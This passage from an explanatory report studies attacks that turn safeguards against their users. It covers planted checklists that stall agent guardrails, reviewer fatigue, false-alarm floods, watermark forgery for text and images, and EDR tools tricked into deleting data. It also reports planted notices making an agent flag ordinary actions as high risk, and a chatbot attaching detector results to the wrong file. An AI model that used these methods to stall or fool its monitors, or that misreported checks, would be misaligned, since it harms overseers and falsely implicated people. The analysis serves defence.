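| OpenHands | Programming | 36.3× tokens | 25.9× tokens |
| LangGraph | Several agents sharing a task | 148× time | 8.0× time |
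| BrowserGym | Shopping on a website | 131× time | 27.6× time |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 18× tokens | 14.4× time |

The OpenHands and LangGraph averages are for the places where planted text had its largest single effect, which were a project's README file for OpenHands and messages between agents for LangGraph. The OSWorld row reports one comparison, in which tokens rose 18-fold and time 14.4-fold.

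The largest figure, 148 times, came from a single check that took just over twelve minutes (730.8 seconds) and was far from typical. In the same system, healthcare tasks used 12.3 times as many tokens on average under attack, but legal tasks used only 1.3 times as many.

OpenHands has no separate guardrail. The model that proposes an action also rates its risk, and it tends to put the programming task ahead of any checklist, so the researchers planted security notices containing conflicting considerations instead. They report that a notice in the README raised the time spent on safety checks from about 138 seconds per task to over 59 minutes. The 59-minute figure appears to be an estimate, calculated by multiplying the normal time by the average increase in tokens. The notices also made the model rate some ordinary actions as high risk, which could block legitimate work. A poisoned README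 stays in the project and can affect every developer whose agent reads it.

The OSWorld result is weaker evidence for the attack because the researchers forced the guardrail, ShieldAgent, to keep writing past its usual stopping point of about 170 tokens per check. An attacker who can only plant text in a file can't do that. According to the paper, guardrails trained to give short answers resist planted text.

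Several agents often share one guardrail, so a poisoned document can also delay people who never opened it. In one LangGraph test, four worker agents shared a guardrail that handled one check at a time. A single poisoned worker occupied it for more than twelve minutes. The other three waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system's total output fell by 23.3%. Running several checks in parallel would presumably shorten the delays for other agents, though each long check would still use computing power they need.

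### Defences that moved the problem

The first defense tested was a filter that detects prompt injection. It scored typical injections at 1.0 and the planted checklists below 0.001. The checklists are fluent prose about safety, so a search for gibberish or known attack phrases would miss them too.

A limit on tokens or time does end the analysis, but possibly before there is a verdict, and the system must then fail open or fail closed. The researchers tested both on ten shopping tasks with a limit of 30 seconds per check:

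| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 5 |
| Attack, action allowed after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, action blocked after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 34 |

A difference of one or two tasks out of ten is too small to mean much, but the events within the tasks are more informative. When the system failed open, the agent entered payment details and submitted a purchase even though ten checks had timed out. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions.

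An operator can't count on solving the problem by buying a better model. Zhou and colleagues argue that a more capable guardrail can make matters worse because it follows the planted structure more faithfully, though their own results are mixed. The same text slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by only 6.9. However, a model that already writes at length shows a smaller ratio for the same amount of added text. Analyses by Qwen3.5-9B grew at most 26 times, yet one average reached 521,697 characters, the longest in the study, and the operator has to pay for all of that text.

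### Guardrails that write less

If a guardrail outputs only a label, an attacker has no written reasoning to prolong. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) trained the same model with and without written reasoning and found that both versions performed about equally well. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that making a guardrail redo its reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text, and that a label-only version was about a hundred times faster. The reasoning an attacker would prolong therefore rarely affects the verdicts of these guardrails.

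Both studies mostly concern moderation, or deciding whether a message or answer is harmful. An agent's action may be harder to judge, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* acknowledges that existing tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

Results from a working product suggest that letting a guardrail reason has some value. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail with two stages. The first writes one token, to block or allow an action, and the second writes out its reasoning about only the actions the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions it should have blocked, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond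 what the user wanted.

This guardrail is also hard to reach with planted text because it reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the pages and files the agent has fetched. Planted text could still get through if the agent copied it into a command. The restriction also means that the guardrail can't check whether the agent found a detail, such as a job number, in a file or made it up. Zhou and colleagues say that in Claude Code's auto mode, as in OpenHands, the agent's own model rates the risk, but Anthropic says auto mode uses a separate classifier.

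If the guardrail blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. An attacker who could provoke that many blocks would shift these decisions from the guardrail to the user.

### People who approve too much

ESET warned that attackers could exploit the delays caused by human review. They could also exploit reviewers who approve dangerous requests. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic guardrail blocked 89% of the commands.

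Anthropic published these figures to justify making the guardrail the default, and the testers may have been more careless than a developer at work because they weren't risking their own projects. But ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, while rejecting 39% of the plans it proposes. People evidently read some of what an agent shows them, but stop reading requests to run commands after they have seen many of them.

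Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. An attacker may not need to overload users who have already stopped reading requests.

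### Alert fatigue

Security analysts have had this problem for decades and call it alert fatigue. People who must check many alarms, most of them false, begin to miss the real ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied alerts shown to doctors and set out two possible mechanisms. The amount of work may overload people, or they may respond less to an alert they have seen repeatedly. An attacker could exploit the first by triggering many different alarms, or the second by triggering the same alarm many times.

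The evidence that false alarms make people miss real attacks is complicated. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 people, recruited partly from computer security courses, judged whether alarms about suspicious logins deserved further investigation. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
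|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The extra false alarms didn't significantly reduce the share of real ones that people caught, but the people who saw them took 40% longer and passed on many more false alarms for somebody else to check. That increase is partly arithmetic, because both groups judged about three quarters of all alarms correctly, and a group that sees few real alarms will have more false ones among those it passes on. The session lasted under an hour, so it provides little evidence about an eight-hour shift.

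People miss a larger share of real cases when those cases become very rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated luggage search in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Real attacks can be rarer still. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large security centre were linked to a real attack.

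### Deliberate false alarms

An attacker can add false alarms so that real ones make up a smaller share of the total. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) call this a prevalence denial attack in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*. They note that even a trained and motivated analyst can start to get worse at spotting threats in under 20 minutes.

Tools for causing this kind of overload have existed since at least 2008. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes two programs, Stick and Snot, that read the patterns a network monitor uses to recognise attacks and generated harmless traffic to match them. Like the people who copied Anthropic's refusal string, their users knew exactly what would trigger the safeguard. The makers of Snort, a widely used monitor, responded by requiring at least three pieces of traffic to raise an alarm instead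 of one. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) proposed making each alarm harder to trigger as the flood grows.

The following example is invented. A company's monitors raise 100 false alarms and 10 real ones a day, and its staff can review 200. They review all 110 and find all ten real incidents. An attacker then adds 2,000 false alarms. If the staff review alarms in random order, the number of real incidents they can expect to see is

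10 × 200 / 2,110 ≈ 0.95,

or about one instead of ten. There is a 37% chance that they see none at all. A much smaller flood would still do damage, since 290 extra false alarms are enough to halve the number of incidents seen. The calculation also assumes that reviewers judge every alarm correctly and work no more slowly than before, so the real result would probably be worse.

This company started with spare capacity, which many companies lack. Prophet Security, a vendor with an interest in the subject, surveyed 250 security professionals, who reported that their teams left 28% of alerts uninvestigated (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, 2026).

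### Ranking and grouping

Reviewers can check the most suspicious alarms first instead of working in random order. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that ranks an alert higher if, for example, several different kinds of alert have affected the same computer within an hour. In one set of 44 true and 9,142 false alerts, it put 43 of the true ones in the top tenth. Ranking by severity label alone put an average of 28.6 there. In the invented company, 200 reviews cover almost a tenth of the 2,110 alarms, so an equally good ranking would show the staff nine or ten of the ten incidents.

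But the false alerts in that test weren't designed to rank highly. If 200 of the attacker's 2,000 alarms outrank every real incident, the staff spend the whole day on them and see no incidents, which is worse than choosing at random. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could raise high-risk decoys, such as by noisily attacking a web server while moving quietly through the rest of the network. They reply that such decoys work equally well without their ranking. That may be true for a team that already looks at the most alarming alerts first, but not for one that picks at random. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, also consider priority levels insufficient against a targeted flood. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) treats ranking as a game in which the defender chooses an order knowing that attackers will adapt to it.

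Grouping reduces the number of items instead of reordering them. If the 2,000 false alarms come from a few sources and software combines them into 20 groups, the staff have 130 items to review and can once again see all ten incidents.

| Invented example | Items to review | Real incidents seen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 110 | 10 |
| Flood, random order | 2,110 | about 1 |
| Flood, good ranking | 2,110 | 9 or 10 |
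| Flood, 200 decoys ranked above every incident | 2,110 | 0 |
| Flood combined into 20 groups | 130 | 10 |

The attacker can respond by making every alarm look different so that the software doesn't group any of them, but that takes more work than repeating one alarm 2,000 times. Making the real attack resemble the decoys is more dangerous, because the software may then group it with them, and a reviewer who checks one or two examples and dismisses the rest will dismiss the attack too.

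Huang and Zhu list two other remedies, training reviewers and hiring more of them. Training takes time and may not work. Hiring helps, but the invented company would need more than ten times the staff to review every alarm in the flood, and the attacker could send more. Huang and Zhu instead propose deliberately hiding some alerts so that reviewers have enough time for the others. In their simulations, the risk was lowest when operators ignored a certain share of alerts, but this result assumes that people judge more accurately when they have longer to look.

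## How can a watermark be forged, and what happens when a detector is wrong?

An attacker forges a watermark so that a detector will quickly misidentify where a text or picture came from, unlike an attacker who overloads a guardrail to delay its verdict.

A forged watermark can harm a developer's customers as well as the developer. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that some watermarks encode a customer's identity, so a forger could incriminate a particular customer. The paper adds that spoofing can help someone escape blame. Once people know forgery is possible, a developer whose model did produce a harmful text can claim that a forger wrote it.

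### Counting green words

Most research on text watermarks deals with red-green schemes. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it scores every token in its vocabulary. A red-green scheme adjusts those scores:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to pick a share of the vocabulary, perhaps a quarter. These tokens are green for this position, and the rest are red.
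2. The software adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens.
3. The model chooses its next token from the adjusted scores, and the software picks a new green list for the position after it.

The model can still choose a red token when no green one fits, so the text reads normally. But it contains more green tokens than chance would produce, and anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists and count them. The detector turns the count into a score:

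*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

Here *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens, and *g* is the green share of the vocabulary. A writer who doesn't know the lists would use about *gT* green tokens, so the numerator measures the excess over that number, and the denominator measures how much the count varies by chance. Gloaguen and colleagues treat a text as watermarked if *z* is above 4. In theory, about three in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed that threshold by chance.

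Take a text of 200 tokens with a green share of 0.25. Chance would produce 50 green tokens, give or take about six. If the text contains 90, then

*z* = (90 − 50) / √37.5 ≈ 6.5

and the detector reports a watermark. It would still report one if the text contained only 75.

### Keeping the mark and changing the meaning

The simplest way to forge a watermark is to edit a few words in a text that a watermarked model wrote, which researchers call piggyback spoofing. In the example above, a token's colour depends on the token itself and the one before it, so replacing one token can change at most two colours, and replacing five can change at most ten. At worst, all ten were green and turn red, which leaves *G* = 80 and *z* ≈ 4.9, so the detector still reports a watermark.

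The loss is usually much smaller. Before the edits, 45% of the tokens were green, and about a quarter of the affected tokens will be green afterwards by chance. Five replacements should therefore reduce the number of green tokens by about two, which leaves *z* at about 6.2.

Replacing a few words can reverse what a text says. In *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a watermarked tribute to a Canadian award winner. An attacker turned the winner from a problem-solver into a troublemaker and replaced the other compliments with insults. The share of green words fell only from 95% to 85%. When the attacker edited just the second half, it fell to 92%. A reader who trusted the detector would conclude that the model had written an attack on a real person, when it had written most of the words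 but none of the insults.

This attack exploits a watermark's ability to survive editing. Developers design watermarks this way because a mark is of little use if a student can erase it by changing a few words. But the detector only counts colours, so the mark also survives a forger's edits.

A developer can make the mark more fragile by letting the green list depend on more of the preceding tokens. Each edit then disturbs more colours. This table repeats the calculation for five replaced tokens in the same 200-token text:

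| Preceding tokens that set the green list | Colours that five edits can change | *z* in the worst case | *z* on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 15 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

With a context of four preceding tokens, the average forger would easily keep the mark after light editing, though a very unlucky one could lose it, so a longer context does little against this kind of forgery. Gloaguen and colleagues report that a longer context does make spoofing harder in general, but also makes the mark easier to remove. Spoofing is probably harder because a forger who wants to imitate the mark must learn a separate green list for every combination of preceding tokens.

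### Using answers from the detector

To write something entirely new, a forger can change a word, submit the text to the detector, and keep the change if the result moves towards "watermarked". The search that produced the Jamming suffixes worked similarly. Gloaguen and colleagues describe a related method in which the forger consults the watermarked model, rather than the detector, at every step of writing.

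*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes detector feedback as impractical for many attackers because it takes many queries and requires access to the detector. A developer can give forgers less information by limiting queries and reporting only yes or no. Closing the detector to the public would stop this attack, but it would also prevent a falsely accused person from checking the result.

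### Training a model to imitate the mark

The most flexible way to forge a watermark is to train another model on a watermarked model's answers. The second model learns the statistical preference for green tokens without access to the key, and can then write watermarked text on any subject.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of forgery in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. They added a red-green watermark to Llama 2-Chat, which usually refuses harmful requests. They then collected its watermarked answers, threw out the refusals, and trained Alpaca, a less cautious model, on the rest. On a set of toxic questions, Llama 2-Chat gave harmful replies 0% of the time and the trained Alpaca 71%. Alpaca's harmful replies had a median p-value of 0.002, which means an unmarked text would score as high as the typical forgery only once in 500 tries.

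The 71% compares with 80% before this training, so the attack put a safe model's mark on the output of a model, Alpaca, that was already giving mostly harmful replies. The mark was also rather weak. A threshold of *z* = 4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00003, and at least half of these replies would not have reached it, even though their median length was 593 tokens. In slices of 200 tokens, the median p-value was 0.04, which one unmarked text in 25 would reach by chance.

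Gu and colleagues concluded that a watermark should be used only to detect that some model wrote a text, not to blame a particular model. They acknowledged that a person could produce marked text by following the watermarking procedure by hand, but thought this hardly mattered because anyone who did so would be acting suspiciously. That is reasonable if only the author of a text could have marked it, but it doesn't protect someone whose words a stranger has rewritten to add a watermark and then passed around.

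#### Stronger imitations

A model trained this way learns the victim's style and knowledge along with the watermark, which leaves the mark faint. An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, tried to separate the two. They trained a small model on the victim's answers and compared its token scores with those of the same model before training. Averaged over many texts, the differences due to subject matter should mostly cancel out and leave the watermark's regular bias. DITTO adds this bias to the scores of a model the attacker controls:

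*new score* = *old score* + *α* × *estimated bias*

A larger *α* produces a stronger forged mark, which can evidently be easier to detect than a real one. When the victim was a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a red-green watermark, the detector flagged 86% of DITTO's creative writing and 68% of the victim's own. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts.

DITTO also worked on the text version of SynthID, Google's watermark, but only for some kinds of writing. The researchers tested it on an open Llama model to which they had applied SynthID, not on Google's own service. The detector flagged 84% of the forged creative writing, compared with 98% of creative writing with a genuine watermark. For book reports, it flagged 13% of the forgeries, hardly more than the 9% it flagged when the same small model wrote without a watermark.

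That 9% should have been 1%. Across the tests of unmarked text in the same comparison, between 6% and 15% exceeded a threshold that only 1% should have exceeded. The thresholds evidently didn't suit this material, so DITTO's success rates are probably somewhat too high. A detector's stated false-positive rate may also not hold for the texts people submit to it.

*RLSpoofer* gives the forger the harder task of rewriting an existing text so that it carries the watermark and keeps its meaning. The attack needs only 100 pairs of a text and its watermarked rewrite, and no access to the detector. Training rewards the forger's model for using words that are more likely in the watermarked version than in the original, particularly where several words would fit. The model gets little reward for changing numbers, for example, because they seldom have a suitable substitute.

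The researchers tested six watermarks and compared their attack with the earlier attacks, which they gave as many as 10,000 examples. The table shows how often a rewrite by a four-billion-parameter model both triggered the detector and stayed close to the original meaning.

| Watermark | Method of Gu and colleagues | DITTO | RLSpoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 57.0% | 36.5% | 58.0% |
| EWD | 51.3% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
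| SWEET | 37.3% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| Unigram | 28.0% | 2.3% | 54.8% |
| PF | 6.0% | 3.5% | 62.0% |
| PMark | 21.5% | 16.5% | 36.3% |

The first four are red-green schemes. PF and PMark change how the model picks a token instead of raising some tokens' scores, and they are meant to leave the overall distribution of words unchanged. They resisted the older attacks well, but PF was the easiest of the six for RLSpoofer to forge.

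The PF result may be fragile, though. With 50 examples the success rate was only about 21%, and with 200 it fell back to about 25%. For two of the red-green schemes, more examples always helped a little. An attacker without access to a real service's detector couldn't easily tell which attempt had gone well.

DITTO did worse here than in its own paper partly because the rewrites had to preserve meaning. On EWD, 94.3% of its rewrites triggered the detector, but only 56.0% also preserved the meaning. Preserving meaning matters less to a forger publishing a fake news story than to one trying to get somebody's genuine essay flagged as AI-written. Huang and colleagues used a Llama model with eight billion parameters as the victim model, so these figures don't show how a current commercial model would fare.

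### Looking for traces of forgery

Forged text may be detectable when it comes from a model trained to imitate the watermark. Such a model learns which tokens are green after common phrases because its training data contains many examples of them, but it has too few examples of rare phrases to do the same. Its green tokens therefore tend to cluster in familiar wording, while the genuine software uses the key to favour green tokens everywhere.

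Gloaguen and colleagues turned this into a test. For each token, they look up how common the surrounding phrase is in a large collection of text, then measure the correlation *S* between that frequency and whether the token is green. A genuine text can show some correlation too, because the watermark has little influence where only one word fits. They therefore have the real model continue the suspicious text from its first 25 tokens, which gives a control text with its own correlation *S*′. In simplified form, the test is

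*Z* = (*S* − *S*′) / √(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)

where *n* and *n*′ are the lengths of the two texts. If the suspicious text is genuine, *Z* should be close to zero.

The test catches nearly all forgeries if it has enough text. The next table shows the range of results across several watermark settings and two kinds of imitation, including the method of Gu and colleagues. The test was set to flag about 1% of genuine texts as forgeries.

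| Length in tokens | Share of forgeries caught |
|---|---|
| 500 | 16–62% |
| 1,000 | 37–93% |
| 2,000 | 73–100% |
| 3,000 | 91–100% |

In English, 3,000 tokens is more than 2,000 words. A developer can reach that length by joining several texts from the same source, which is effective against a forger who publishes a lot. It won't help with a single two-paragraph forgery, which may be enough to embarrass a company. The researchers also expect that a forger who knew about the test could learn the lists in a way that leaves fewer traces.

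Piggyback forgeries, which are made by editing genuine watermarked text, should pass the researchers' test regardless of length. The researchers checked that the test doesn't wrongly flag genuine watermarked text that people have edited. This is a sensible property, but it means the test should also pass a tribute that someone has edited into an insult.

The test requires the secret key, and its more powerful form also requires the model, so in practice the developer would run it. But a developer accused of producing harmful text has an interest in finding that somebody forged it, so an outside examiner with access to the key would be more convincing.

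### Tying the mark to the meaning

Piggyback spoofing works because the watermark survives edits that change the text's meaning. Liu and colleagues propose a watermark that such edits would remove. They point out that this is difficult because the mark must survive harmless edits, such as swapped synonyms, but not hostile ones, such as an inserted slur. Another difficulty is that in the usual schemes a token's colour depends only on the tokens before it, so if a forger changes the last word of a sentence from "good" to "bad", every earlier token keeps its colour.

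Their scheme bases the green list on the entire text:

1. A separate model reads the text and produces a green list from its meaning. The researchers trained this model to give nearly the same list for a paraphrase and a different list when someone reverses the sentiment or adds abuse.
2. A language model paraphrases the text, favouring tokens on that list.
3. To check a text later, the detector produces a new list from the text it receives and counts the green tokens.

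If a forger turns praise into abuse, the detector produces a different green list, and the original green tokens no longer stand out. The researchers report that the method protects strongly against reversed sentiment and inserted abuse on two benchmarks, while the watermark still survives paraphrasing.

However, someone has to decide which changes count as hostile, and the model can detect only the kinds it has learned. Changing a dose in medical advice or a date in an alibi doesn't reverse the sentiment or add abuse, so the model could miss it. The scheme also watermarks any text it receives, regardless of who wrote it, so someone could submit another person's essay and get back a paraphrase with a genuine watermark.

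### Signatures

A digital signature offers much stronger protection against forgery. The developer signs a text with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A forger who studies any number of signed texts still can't produce a valid signature for a new one. *DITTO* ends by calling for a cryptographic link of this kind between a text and the model that produced it.

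An ordinary signature covers the exact content, so it no longer matches if someone changes one word. This stops the piggyback forger, but it also lets a student who wants to hide the use of AI remove the proof by changing a word. Some researchers have built signatures or similar cryptographic guarantees into the watermark itself. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, these schemes resist spoofing better but sacrifice other properties that developers want, which has kept them out of practical use.

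Whether to use a signature or a durable mark depends on what the detector is for. A newspaper that wants to prove it published a statement can use a signature, because it has no reason to remove it. A school looking for unacknowledged AI writing can't rely on a signature, because the student would remove it. The school needs a durable mark, and has to accept that such a mark can end up on text the model didn't write.

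### Putting a mark on a real photograph

An image watermark is a faint pattern spread over the pixels. The detector checks for the pattern but cannot determine how it got there. An attacker who can estimate the pattern, for instance by comparing marked pictures with unmarked ones, can try adding it to a real photograph. If this works, the photograph looks the same but tests as AI-made. A pattern that is the same in every picture is easier to copy than one that varies with the picture's content. The experiments on text don't show how well a particular image watermark would resist forgery.

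A real photograph can also carry a watermark without any forgery. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that a SynthID mark means Google's AI created or edited all or part of a picture. If someone uses an AI tool to remove a passer-by from a photograph, the result can therefore carry the same mark as a fully AI-generated picture. Such photographs are becoming more common. Chawake (2026), in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone*, reports that Apple's phone software now adds SynthID to some AI-edited photos as well as to pictures from its image generator.

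An attacker could exploit this by taking someone else's news photograph, asking an AI tool for a change too small to notice, and posting the result. The detector would correctly report that AI had edited the picture, and many people would conclude that the event never happened. The photographer could respond with the original file, but only after the marked copy had spread.

A watermark's durability also helps an attacker who forges it. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes a mark that Google designed to remain detectable after cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. Pictures often go through these changes as people share them, so a mark that someone has added to a real photograph would probably spread with it.

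### When the signed record contradicts the watermark

Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed provenance record to a picture. The best-known system is Content Credentials. A record may list the camera that took the picture, the programs that edited it and whether any of them used AI. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the file, so a checker can tell if the picture was changed after it was signed.

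The signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete. Suppose someone generates a picture with AI, discards its record, and crops it in an ordinary editing program, which saves it with a new signed record that mentions only the crop. The new signature is valid, and the AI watermark is still in the pixels. A tool that checks the record reports an edited picture with no sign of AI, while a tool that checks for the watermark reports that AI was used.

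The same contradiction can arise with a real photograph if someone adds a watermark before the editing program signs the file. A mark added afterwards would break the record, because the fingerprint would no longer match. The possible combinations have quite different explanations:

| Signed record | Watermark | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with no mention of AI | Found | The signing program had no record of earlier AI work, somebody forged the mark before signing, or the detector is wrong |
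| Valid, lists an AI tool | Not found | The tool adds no watermark, or somebody removed it before signing |
| Broken | Found | Somebody changed the file after signing, perhaps with an AI tool |
| Missing | Found | A website or a screenshot dropped the record of an AI picture or an AI-edited photograph |

A platform that checks only the watermark or only the record will miss the contradiction. One that checks both needs a rule for disagreements. Always trusting the watermark would let an attacker discredit a real photograph by marking it, while always trusting the record would let an attacker pass off an AI picture as real by signing it with a program that has no information about its history. The platform would do better to report the conflict and ask for the original file. A camera file with an intact record and no watermark is good evidence that the watermark was added later, provided the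 camera's signing key is secure.

### SynthID opens to the public

SynthID is the most important case in practice because so many people can now check for it. Google introduced it in 2023. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reported that it had marked over 20 billion pieces of content and that the company was still testing a separate detector with journalists and other media professionals. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced on 7 October a standalone public detector that covers content from Google's AI and its industry partners' tools.

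Fact-checkers already relied on the mark by then. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes a widely shared picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, in which the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark. The system worked as Google intended, and successes like this give people a reason to believe the detector the next time. People would presumably also have believed the detector if it had found a watermark in a real photograph.

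Two weeks after the public release, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said this was wrong. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

This appears to have been a mistake by the detector, with no attacker involved. A politician's denial isn't conclusive, since an aide might have used an AI editing tool without mentioning it. But Google responded by changing the detector, which suggests the fault lay in how the software read the images or reported the result. The five cases aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because that would also require knowing how many real images the detector correctly cleared. They do show that a false result can affect people whose opponents would be glad to use it against them. A platform that acts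 on such results could also remove their posts or accounts.

### Errors in the chatbot

Earlier errors came from checks in the Gemini app, where a user uploads a file and asks the chatbot whether Google's AI made it. The Intercept (2026) tried this in January with a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that the image contained markers of manipulation with Google's AI, but in the third test it answered that Google's AI had not made the image.

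Schenk (2026, *Warning*) found a more regular fault in July while checking a video for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. When a chat contained several files, Gemini seemed to mix up their results, and under certain conditions it consistently produced both false positives and false negatives.

The watermark may not have been at fault in either case. Google says that Gemini checks for the mark and also uses "its own reasoning" to compose a reply. The user reads a language model's account of the detector's result, and the model can attach a correct result to the wrong file. A standalone detector shows its result directly. Until Gemini is more reliable, anyone who uses it to check for watermarks should check one file per chat and repeat the test, as The Intercept did.

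A negative answer also doesn't rule out AI generation. Google's help page says that Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, although other companies have started using SynthID. Gemini would therefore miss a picture from another company's generator, even if it had a SynthID watermark. The public detector has a wider scope, but it still can't identify AI-generated pictures that were never watermarked.

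### Has anyone done this deliberately?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone forging an AI watermark to discredit a real text or photograph. The known false results with SynthID look like errors, and the successful forgeries of text watermarks took place in laboratories, mostly on small open models.

This is weak evidence that the attack is still rare, because a forged mark, a forgotten AI edit and a faulty detector all produce the same message. An investigator would need the original file, and often the developer's help, to tell them apart. A competent forger would choose a victim who no longer had the original.

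Attackers have had little need to forge watermarks so far, because they can simply claim that an inconvenient photograph is AI-generated. A trusted public detector makes that lie riskier, since any reader can upload the photograph and find no watermark. The attacker's best response is to add a forged watermark before anyone checks.

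## Can bans, reports and automatic deletion be aimed at innocent people?

A forged watermark is false evidence and does harm only if somebody believes it, but some safeguards act on false evidence automatically. Antivirus software may delete a file as soon as it detects something suspicious, and a platform may suspend an account before its owner can object.

Safeguards that delete data, disconnect computers or report people to the police can do more lasting harm than a guardrail that wrongly blocks one answer, which the user can often get around by rewording the request. A deleted database may be gone for good, a disconnected computer is of little use until an administrator reconnects it, and nobody can undo an arrest. These safeguards usually target the owner of the account or computer where suspicious material is found, so an attacker only has to plant the material there to get the victim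 blamed.

### Security software that deletes the wrong file

The best-documented precedent is endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors computers and servers for signs of an attack. Malware could be anywhere, so EDR products, like antivirus programs, can delete almost any file, including files that an ordinary user doesn't have permission to delete.

SafeBreach (2022), a security company, found a way for an ordinary user to use this power. The product detects a malicious file and records its location, then deletes whatever is there. The attacker plants a file that the product will detect, then redirects that location to a different file before the deletion. Normally there isn't enough time for this, but the researcher got some products to postpone the deletion until the computer restarted. His attack program used the harmless EICAR test file as bait, so it didn't need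 real malware.

Six of the 11 products Yair (2022) tested in *Aikido Turning EDRs to Malicious Wipers* were vulnerable: Microsoft Defender, Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, SentinelOne's EDR, Trend Micro Apex One, Avast and AVG. The attack on Microsoft's two products could delete only whole folders. Microsoft, Trend Micro and the owner of Avast and AVG released fixes, but SafeBreach lists none from SentinelOne. Yair explains that he hadn't managed to make the other five products postpone a deletion, so they may not be safe either. Elastic's *Potential Evasion via Boot Time Removal Tool* warns of a related problem, in which other programs direct Defender's startup clean-up component against security software.

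### Text that gets a database deleted

*EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* (Bar and Cohen, 2023) describes an attack that, unlike Yair's, doesn't require a program running on the victim's computer. Many scanners recognise malware by a byte signature, a short sequence of characters from a known malicious file. Bar and Cohen reduced one signature to 15 characters and looked for places where a stranger could get it recorded. Web servers log details that each visitor's browser sends, and websites store what new users type into a registration form. When they submitted the signature by these routes, Defender deleted the log or the entire database. Kaspersky's EDR product for Linux reacted to the same signature.

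Filling in a public form can be enough to carry out the attack described in Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss*. The article makes the attack sound harder than it is by stating that attackers must first have access to the files or databases.

Some products were harder to trigger. Trend Micro's product reacted only when the signature came at the start of a file, a restriction much like the one EICAR adopted for its test file in 2003. Products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and SentinelOne, which use machine learning, weren't vulnerable to this attack. But SentinelOne's product had failed Yair's test, so resistance to one attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

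Microsoft released a fix in April 2023 and another that December, and the researchers found ways around both. *EDR = Erase Data Remotely* (Bar and Cohen, 2024) listed three routes as closed and ten as still open. The open routes included attacks on several kinds of database that the first fix had seemed to protect. One open route let an ordinary user make Defender delete its own record of past detections, which investigators would want after a break-in. The second fix also created a new weakness by making Defender trust files with a certain structure. The researchers could give malware that structure so that Defender missed it.

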